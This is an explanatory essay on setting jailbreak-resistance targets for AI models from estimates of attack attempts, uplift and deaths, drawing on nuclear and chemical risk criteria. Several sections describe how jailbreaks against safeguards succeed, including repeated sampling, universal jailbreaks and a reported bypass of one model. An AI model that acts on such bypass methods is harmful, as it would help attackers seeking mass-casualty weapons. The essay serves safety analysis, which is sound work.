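# Deriving jailbreak-resistance targets from estimates of how many people would attempt an attack

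## What the calculation is and what goes into it

A jailbreak-resistance target is a limit on how often an AI system's safeguards may fail against people who want its help with a mass-casualty attack. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep people from using their language models' knowledge of biology and chemistry to make weapons, but some users will look for ways around the safeguards. No developer can promise to stop all of them, so someone has to decide how often the safeguards may fail. One way is to set the number of expected deaths a year that the public would accept from the system, estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and solve for the largest acceptable chance that a given attacker gets the model's help.

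Suppose a developer's tests find that 1 in 100 determined attackers would get past its safeguards. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how many people try. One serious attempt every ten years would lead to an average of one bypass every thousand years, while a hundred attempts a year would lead to an average of one bypass every year. The damage also depends on how much the model's help improves an attacker's chances and how many people a successful attack would kill.

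### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen a conversation as it happens and cut off an answer that looks dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds identity checks, account bans and reports to law enforcement. Developers also pay outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a bounty of up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with more than 100 hackers active in an average month.

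A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that the classifiers stop only as a precaution, a narrow one unblocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one works on nearly any request.

A jailbreak does little for an attacker if the model only repeats what a library or search engine would have supplied. Uplift is the increase in an attempt's chance of success when the attacker has the model's unrestricted help. It is measured against the baseline risk, which is the risk that would exist if the AI system were not available. The baseline changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been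 serious then if no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

### The formula and its inverse

The forward calculation multiplies four quantities:

added expected deaths per year = M × b × u × D

Turned round, with a tolerable limit L in place of the deaths, it gives the largest acceptable bypass probability:

b(max) = L / (M × u × D)

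| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Expected number of attempts a year, where an attempt is one person or small group making a sustained effort, over weeks or more, to carry out a mass-casualty attack | attempts per year | 10 |
| b | Chance that one attacker, over a whole attempt, gets help about as useful as the model would give without safeguards | probability | 0.01 |
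| u | Increase in an attempt's chance of success with the model's unrestricted help | difference between two probabilities | 0.05 |
| D | Expected deaths if an attack succeeds | deaths per success | 10,000 |
| L | Largest number of added expected deaths per year that is accepted from the AI system | deaths per year | 10 |

The formula is the expected number of deaths per year with the model available minus the expected number without it. An attempt succeeds with probability p without the model and p + u with its unrestricted help. If a fraction b of attackers gets that help and the rest stay at p, expected deaths per year with the model available are M × D × (p + b × u). Subtracting the baseline, M × D × p, leaves M × b × u × D. Because p cancels, an analyst needs only the increase in the chance of success, u, and not the baseline chance.

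The values in the last column are invented for illustration. With no safeguards, b is 1, and the model adds 10 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5,000 expected deaths a year. With a bypass probability of 1 in 100, it adds 50. That figure is a long-run average, equivalent to one extra successful attack about every 200 years that kills 10,000 people. If the limit is 10 expected deaths a year, the inverse formula gives b(max) = 10 / 5,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, so the developer's bypass probability is five times too high.

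Now change only the number of attempts. At one a year, b(max) rises to 1 in 50 and the same safeguards pass comfortably. At a hundred a year it falls to 1 in 5,000 and they fail by a factor of fifty. An error in M carries straight through to the answer, and so does an error in u or D. (If b(max) comes out above 1, the model would meet the limit with no safeguards.)

None of the inputs is easy to get. L is a choice, and regulators of nuclear plants and chemical works have made similar choices for decades, sometimes as a line on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. M has to be estimated from sparse evidence about how many people want to carry out an attack and act on it. Even when M is small, the expected harm can be large if D is very large. Anthropic gives this as its reason for putting biological threats with pandemic potential first, even if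 attempts are rare. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that without mitigations, AI systems past a certain level of skill would raise expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Published "uplift" figures are easily mistaken for u, but they are often ratios of test scores. In a trial that Anthropic ran with its model Claude Opus 4, people who had the model without safeguards scored 63% on a two-day planning exercise, and people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times. But every participant's plan still contained critical failures, so u could be close to zero, because a much better plan that would still fail kills nobody. u could also be substantial if a real attacker with months to spare could find and fix the failures.

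The formula resembles two published ones but is simpler. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the risk in a world without the AI assistant. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same three factors and subtraction for cyber and biological misuse, though they found the evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical threshold.

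Neither has a term quite like b. In the model that Clymer and colleagues built, safeguards slow attackers down. Someone who would have needed r requests still reaches the same chance of success, but later, by the time it takes to jailbreak r answers. The safeguards reduce risk because many attackers would give up before then. This is probably more realistic than treating a bypass as something that either happens or does not. It also requires much more data: a curve of requests answered against hours spent for every member of the red team (the people a developer pays to attack its own safeguards), plus a guess at how long real attackers persist. The single number b reduces all of this to something like the share of attackers who would persist long enough to get what they need.

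### Why b is a figure per attacker

Most published numbers on jailbreaks are not estimates of b. Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% is the share of a set of test attacks that worked, so it depends on which attacks the testers included. Using 0.044 as b would also be wrong because attackers don't pick prompts at random from a benchmark, but drop the ones that fail and keep the ones that work.

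The measured success rate also depends on how the answers are marked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind succeeded 96.0% of the time when the marking program only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the responses counted as successes by the phrase check did not answer the request.

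The chance that a single query succeeds can also be very different from b. If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Even if p is only 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 tries. They chose 392 because an earlier study had allowed one jailbreak method that many tries per request and its rival only one, and had declared the first method more effective.

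Experiments also show the effect, at least on older models. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. It complied with none in the main benchmark. When they drew 100 answers to each unchanged request, at least one passed the stricter judge for half the requests, although some of the answers in the pool were incoherent or off topic.

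The 63% also differs from b, because a weapon takes more than one answer. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, which is why b is defined over a whole attempt. An attacker who needs 1,000 tries for each answer would have to make tens of thousands of tries, with a fair chance of losing the account along the way. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and the attacker can then use it to get every answer.

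Independence between queries is also doubtful. If the rate is 0.1% because one request in a thousand always works and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the chance of success rises with practice. A per-query rate therefore leaves b almost entirely undetermined unless we also specify how real attackers behave.

Nearly every large model can be jailbroken in some way, and Anthropic writes that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming is a kind of existence proof, because it finds examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Such findings are useful for fixing models but are little help in estimating deaths.

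For example, in June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic, the model's developer, suspended it for everyone. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. By Anthropic's own account, the jailbreak therefore provided almost no uplift.

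### What the simple formula assumes

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false, but that all can be made conservative, meaning set so that any error overstates the risk. The simpler formula here rests on four assumptions, and it is less obvious whether errors in these overstate or understate the risk. The figures below again use the invented values from the table.

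- Attackers are independent: one person's success in getting past the safeguards does not change another's chances. A jailbreak that somebody posts online breaks this at once. The average number of deaths can still equal M × b × u × D if b allows for such leaks, but a test on isolated attackers will not capture them, and the harm would arrive in clusters.
- The bypass probability is the same for all. Suppose instead that nine attackers in ten never get through and the tenth does so 10% of the time, which still averages 1%. If that tenth attacker is also the one who could make best use of the help, with an uplift of 0.32 against 0.02 for the others (an average of 0.05, as before), the added deaths are 320 a year and not 50. The error runs the other way if skilled attackers need the model least.
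- M does not depend on b, or on the model being there at all. Anterola and colleagues allow AI to change the volume of attacks as well as their success, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found a general rise in the number of attacks in its scenarios, as AI lets attackers launch more of them or draws in new people. Newcomers matter even when the safeguards hold. If the model tempts two more people a year to try, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding unaided, they add 200 expected deaths a year with b at zero. Strong safeguards might also put people off, which would lower M.
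- A blocked attacker is no better off than without the AI. If blocked attackers in fact pick up a tenth of the full uplift from harmless-looking questions and narrow jailbreaks, the added deaths come to about 545 a year, and nearly all of them come from people whom the safeguards "stopped". On the other side, an attacker who wastes a month on refusals, or whom the developer reports to the police, ends up worse off than before.

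The work follows a fixed order. Someone has to set the limit L first, before anyone knows which systems will pass. Analysts then count attempts, estimate uplift and deaths per success, and solve for b(max). The developer tests its safeguards against that figure. The last step is to judge how much the verdict would change if the inputs, especially M, were wrong.

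## How nuclear and chemical safety set limits on deaths

Regulators of nuclear reactors and chemical plants set their equivalents of L for two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the chance that a plant causes the death of a particular person, such as someone who lives beside it, in a given year. Societal risk concerns how often an accident could kill many people at once. A plant in a desert and a plant in a city can pose the same individual risk to their nearest neighbours, but an accident at the city plant could kill thousands.

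Individual limits are the simpler kind. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They are a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. HSE treats 1 in a million a year as very low. It says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better (construction killed about 1 in 21,000 of its workers in 1999–2000) and a hazard that came near the limits would usually cause public alarm first.

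### Building an F-N curve

Societal risk is harder to limit because it is not a single number. Suppose three kinds of accident can happen at a chemical site, A. The figures are fictitious.

| Accident at site A | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Explosion | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 10 | 0.01 |
| Toxic cloud | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 0.01 |

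For each number N, the F-N curve shows F(N), the combined frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F(1) is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0111 a year. Only the explosion and the toxic cloud kill more than one, so F(N) is 0.0011 for any N from 2 to 10. Only the cloud kills more than 10, so F(N) is 0.0001 from 11 to 100. Above 100 it is zero. The graph steps down from left to right. Engineers usually put both axes on logarithmic scales so that one graph can show both accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill thousands.

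The sum of F(N) over every N is the expected number of deaths per year. An accident that kills 100 people has its frequency counted 100 times, once in each of F(1) to F(100). For site A, the sum is (1 × 0.0111) + (9 × 0.0011) + (90 × 0.0001) = 0.03, which matches the total of the last column.

At a second site, B, the only possible accident kills 100 people and happens on average three times in 10,000 years. Its expected deaths are 0.0003 × 100 = 0.03 a year, the same as at site A, but its curve is flat at 0.0003 from N = 1 to N = 100 and then drops to zero. Site A has a fatal accident about once every 90 years, and usually one person dies. Site B would go more than 3,000 years on average between accidents, each of which would kill 100 people in a day. A regulator cannot tell the sites apart from expected deaths alone, but can by drawing a criterion line on the graph, and may then tolerate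 A while ruling out B.

### From Farmer's line to the 0.1% rule

The idea of drawing such a line goes back to a 1967 paper on where to build reactors, by F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) describes his proposal that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year, and that each possible accident should lie below a limit line on a graph of frequency against the size of the release. Farmer measured the release in curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that escapes easily from a damaged reactor. On logarithmic axes his line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1, so that such an accident only had to be ten times rarer.

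Farmer's line was not yet a criterion line on an F-N graph, because it limited releases rather than deaths, and the number of deaths from a release depends on how many people live nearby. It also applied to accidents one at a time, whereas an F-N curve adds up the frequencies of all accidents at or above a given size. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warns that people sometimes confuse boundary lines like Farmer's, which mark what a regulator will accept, with curves that show how likely an analyst expects accidents of each size to be. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor assumed to meet Farmer's line.

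American regulators had also begun to suggest numbers, but had no good way to check them. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), there was no method for quantifying the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) came out in October 1975. The study estimated how often chains of failures would lead to a release of radioactive material and how many people would die. It plotted the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, alongside similar curves for hazards such as air crashes and dam failures.

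The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island pushed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to define how safe nuclear plants had to be. Its expert advisory committee drafted the first goals in 1980, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two.

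The final policy, from 1986, uses a different comparison. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If the risk of accidental death is roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, the first objective comes to 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC argued that at 0.1% people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about the risk, but also said that a risk above 0.1% would not automatically be significant.

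Neither objective depends on how many people live near the plant. The advisory committee had made this point about the cancer objective in 1985, calling it a limit on individual risk. The 1986 policy does have a societal goal, but it is only qualitative: the risks should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

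Engineers cannot easily test a reactor design directly against a person's chance of dying of cancer, so the NRC's staff worked backwards to frequencies that engineers can estimate, which is the same kind of step as going from L to b(max). Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The staff chose the second figure because existing risk studies suggested that a plant meeting it would also meet the objective for prompt deaths.

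An earlier attempt at this step failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. After several years, NRC staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent, and the NRC abandoned the effort in 1993. Other countries have set stricter figures. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation posted on an internet forum, lists 1 in 100,000 for core damage in France, Russia, Finland and Canada.

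### The British and Dutch lines

HSE's criterion for societal risk is a single point. HSE regards a site as intolerable if the frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Site A passes, because its frequency of such accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year, and site B fails, at about 1 in 3,300 a year.

The figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames, rather than from a theory of how much risk people should bear. HSE's reports on the danger to people living nearby went to Parliament, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE then applied the resulting criterion to similar sites. It cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for burst dams or crowds in sports grounds.

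A single point doesn't set a limit for accidents that kill 10 people or 1,000, so analysts extend it into a line. The line through that point with a slope of −1 is F = 0.01/N, because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch line for chemical sites is F = 0.001/N², which has a slope of −2.

| Deaths (N or more) | HSE's point, extended with a slope of −1 | Dutch line, F = 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
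| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. HSE's point is the highest risk it would tolerate at an existing site, and HSE is stricter where prevention is cheap. For example, it advises against most new housing where a resident's risk of death from a nearby plant would exceed 10 in a million a year, because refusing permission costs much less than altering an existing plant and existing homes.

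The slope determines how much more heavily a large accident counts than several small ones with the same total deaths. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on a line with a slope of −1. Such a line therefore treats one accident with 100 deaths like ten accidents with 10 deaths each. US guidelines for dams also use this slope. With a slope of −2, an accident with 100 deaths has to be 100 times rarer than one with 10.

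The slope also affects the total expected deaths a line allows, which is the sum of F(N) along it. If a site's curve followed the extended British line from 1 death up to 100, its expected deaths would be 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 0.052 a year. If accidents could kill up to a million people, the sum would be about 0.144, and it keeps growing as the largest possible accident grows. Along the Dutch line, the sum never exceeds about 0.0016, however large the accidents get. A line with a slope of −1 therefore gives a particular L only if the size of the worst possible accident is also specified. This matters little for a chemical works, where the number of people within reach of the plant limits the deaths, but it matters more for a pandemic, which can kill people far from where it starts.

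One reason to penalise large accidents more than their deaths alone would justify is that they also do other kinds of damage. The NRC's 1986 policy says that severe core damage can erode public confidence and destabilise the industry, apart from any effect on health. The advisory committee's 1980 draft included a mild penalty, a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, to give operators an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe. If that coefficient is an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people would then be about 16 times as bad, compared with 10 times for a slope of −1 and 100 times for a slope of −2.

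The case against stricter limits for larger accidents is that a death in a large accident is no worse for the victim than a death in a small one, and money spent on making a remote catastrophe even more remote could have prevented more deaths from ordinary causes. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe another objection, which J. H. Bowen made in 1975. Bowen thought it was pointless to demand ever lower frequencies for major disasters if nobody could show that a plant met them. After a disaster, it would be hard to know whether people had been unlucky or the risk analysis had been badly wrong. He preferred to leave the limit where it was and ask for much higher confidence, about 99%, that the plant met it. Bowen's suggestion seems better where the estimates are poor, because a stricter limit does not help if the analysis showing that a plant meets it is off by a factor of a thousand.

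### As low as reasonably practicable

A plant whose risk is below HSE's limit may still have to reduce it. HSE divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, and the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the consultancy Risktec, an operator whose risk is near the top of this middle band may leave out a safety measure only if it is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

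Suppose a new alarm system would halve the risk at site A for 20 years, preventing 0.015 × 20 = 0.3 expected deaths. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth £300,000, ignoring injuries and property damage. If the system cost £400,000, the operator would have to install it, because the cost would exceed the benefit but hardly be grossly disproportionate to it. If it cost £30 million, the operator would almost certainly not have to. The case for spending on safety is stronger for large accidents, since HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major hazard sites, says the judgment should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

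In practice HSE has been less strict than this suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, and asks operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. A site that exceeds the criterion of 50 people in an accident once in 5,000 years gets attention but does not necessarily close. HSE once estimated, counting people harmed, that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded it.

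The American counterpart for radiation is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". The principle is 50 years old and in use around the world, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). On 1 July, the NRC proposed replacing it with set dose limits, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change could speed up the development of new reactors (Gardner, 2026, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*). With dose limits alone, a plant just under the limit would have much less reason to reduce doses further.

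This is part of a wider rewrite of NRC rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* covers eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026. The 0.1% objectives are in a separate policy statement, which the NRC left unchanged from 1986 until at least August 2025.

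### The objection that criterion lines are incoherent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that judging a site by whether its FN-curve crosses a line leads to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the line F = 1/N. System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people and occurs 0.1 times a year, while System 2 has one that kills 100 and occurs 0.01 times a year. Both systems are exactly on the line, so both are just tolerable.

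When the two systems are treated as one, the combined allowance should be the sum of the separate allowances, or 2/N. If each system is just tolerable, the combined system should be too. But its frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more people is 0.11, against an allowance of 0.2, and for 100 or more it is 0.01, against 0.02. It uses at most 55% of its allowance and passes easily, although neither system has changed.

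The problem gets worse if every accident in the example becomes 50% more frequent. Each system alone is then intolerable, at 1.5 times its line. Together they pass, because their combined frequency of 10 or more deaths is 0.165, against an allowance of 0.2. (If the regulator holds the pair to the original line, 1/N, even the original pair fails, with 0.11 against 0.1.) The verdict therefore depends on what counts as one system.

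The inconsistency arises because a criterion line tests a curve only at its worst point, and the two systems have their worst points in different places. Testing only the worst point also causes the unreasonable verdicts. For example, under the extended British line, F = 0.01/N, a site fails if its only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year, which gives 0.011 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve runs exactly along the line from 1 death to 100 passes, although it has 0.052 expected deaths a year, nearly five times as many.

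Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst gives each size of accident a harm score, multiplies it by the frequency and adds up the results. Scores add across systems, so two systems that are each at their limit are together at the combined limit. A regulator who dislikes large accidents can give them extra weight, for example by using N^1.2 as the score. The formula M × b × u × D is the simplest version, in which the score is the number of deaths. It avoids the incoherence, but without extra weight for large accidents it rates site A and site B equally.

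Those who use criterion lines mostly defend them as a rough first test. Four years after the paper, HSE conceded that F-N curves had drawbacks but said that, with few alternatives available, they were helpful if used sensibly. It described its numerical criteria as guidelines to be applied with common sense. The NRC likewise said in 1982 that its numerical objectives should aid professional judgment, not replace it, and in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain for the objectives to serve as licensing standards.

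HSE also addresses part of the boundary problem by defining what counts as one system. Its criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units one company controls at one location, so a company cannot pass by assessing each tank separately. This makes the results predictable, but a site judged against a line can still pass with five times the expected deaths of one that fails.

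HSE also argues that rules which only weigh costs against benefits put no upper bound on risk, while the public regards some risks as unacceptable however large the benefits. That is a good reason to have a limit, but the limit could just as well be on expected disutility. The defence of lines as screening tools is more convincing, provided that someone then examines the site in detail. An inconsistent first test does little harm if it only decides which sites to examine first, but it does more if sites that pass get no further examination, or if companies know that they won't. HSE did not regard the matter as closed and consulted on new policies for societal risk around major hazard sites. *Societal Risk*, an HSE briefing for its technical advisers, sets out technical issues to resolve before any explicit system could go ahead.

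### What the criteria take for granted

All of these criteria require something specific to assess. HSE's criterion covers one company's units on one site, a pipeline or a stretch of railway, and the NRC's objectives apply to people within one mile or ten miles of a plant. The criteria also require an operator whom the regulator can order to make changes. In Britain, whoever creates a risk is usually responsible for controlling it, and an American reactor needs a licence.

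Applying these limits also requires data. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates, which they combine in a risk analysis to estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened. Even these estimates are uncertain. HSE warns that a small sample of past accidents can mislead, that data from a long period may include accidents that developed in a different way, and that changes in technology may undermine the assumption of a constant rate. In its 1986 policy, the NRC acknowledged that some of the uncertainty about reactor accidents came from a lack of direct experience with severe ones.

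The criteria also assume that nobody is trying to cause the accident. The NRC's 1983 version of its goals explicitly left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, on the ground that "there is no basis for measuring risk" in such cases. The NRC intended to keep those risks very low by other means. A Canadian proposal from 1978 limited how often people near a reactor could receive various doses of radiation, and Griesmeyer and Okrent note that sabotage was hard to fit into it. Unlike a failing valve, a saboteur can look for the weakest point and choose when to attack. Deliberate misuse of an AI system is entirely the kind of risk that the NRC left out.

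## Choosing a limit for AI misuse and dividing it up

AI developers have no equivalent of HSE's 50-death criterion or the NRC's 0.1% objectives. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU signed a parallel statement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that the resulting thresholds were still largely qualitative, or described what a model can do rather than how much harm it may cause. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" describes a real concern about biological weapons, but two inspectors could disagree about whether the same model provides it.

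Solving for b(max) therefore requires choosing L and deciding what it covers. A limit of 10 deaths a year is stricter if it applies to the whole industry than if it applies to a single model.

### Proposals for a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the case for giving AI a limit of this kind. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. Its example of a risk threshold is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. The paper doesn't give values for X and Y.

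L is a risk threshold, while companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. In the formula, a capability threshold restricts u and leaves out M, so it would treat a model the same whether one person a decade or a hundred people a year attempted an attack. With the invented values used earlier (an uplift of 0.05 and 10,000 deaths per success), a model without safeguards would add 50 expected deaths a year in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

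In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley would set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at a model that is "substantially" more useful to an attacker than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals, by which they mean more than detectably. They concede that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it successfully. They set the threshold on knowledge anyway, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set cautiously. Ideally, they would give each threshold an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood, but they do not propose a yearly figure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) does not propose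 one either, and offers a way to develop measurable indicators instead of a single definitive threshold.

Experts have reached little agreement on how to set a limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Three methods of setting a risk threshold received similar, lukewarm support: expert opinion (0.63), existing thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). The experts were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. They tended to agree (0.82) that thresholds from other industries may not carry over to AI.

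Rough arithmetic supports that doubt. The NRC's objective for prompt deaths is about 1 in 2 million per person per year. L would be 170 deaths a year if we applied that rate to all 340 million Americans, and 4,000 if we applied it to 8 billion people. If accidents could kill up to a million people, the British line with a slope of −1 allows a site about 0.14 expected deaths a year, and the Dutch line allows about 0.0016. The strictest and most lenient of these figures differ by a factor of more than two million. The regulators wrote their criteria for one site or for the people living around one plant, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a system whose misuse could start a pandemic.

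Specialists in nuclear and aviation safety have also been wary of applying their methods too broadly. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours, but aircraft are a mature technology with many flight-hours to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, an aerospace safety engineer, who argues that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) is less valuable when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The risks of AI misuse fit all three descriptions fairly well.

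### Which harms count

Legislators and companies have been more willing to put numbers on severity. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the changes in the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

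OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, reports that OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Definition | People | Money | Tolerable yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None given |
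| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more killed | $1 billion | None given |
| New York, RAISE Act, final version | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None given |
| OpenAI, framework as scored in 2025 | Thousands killed or injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None given |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built their frameworks mainly around dangerous capabilities. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues described Anthropic's red line for weapons as human-expert level. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic's thresholds trigger specific safety and security standards, and that Google DeepMind uses safety cases for some risks.

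None of these definitions gives a value of L, because none includes a limit on how often the harm may happen. The 2025 scoring gave OpenAI's framework 0% on the criterion that a company should express its tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability. The newest frameworks do not seem to have changed how thresholds are generally set, since *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described them as largely qualitative in September 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers estimate a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but they still have to choose the limit to compare that estimate with.

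HSE's criterion has a similar threshold, 50 deaths, but adds that accidents of that size should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. The California and New York laws use the word "material" instead of a numerical limit on frequency. One developer might consider a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year material, while another might set the threshold at 1 in 50.

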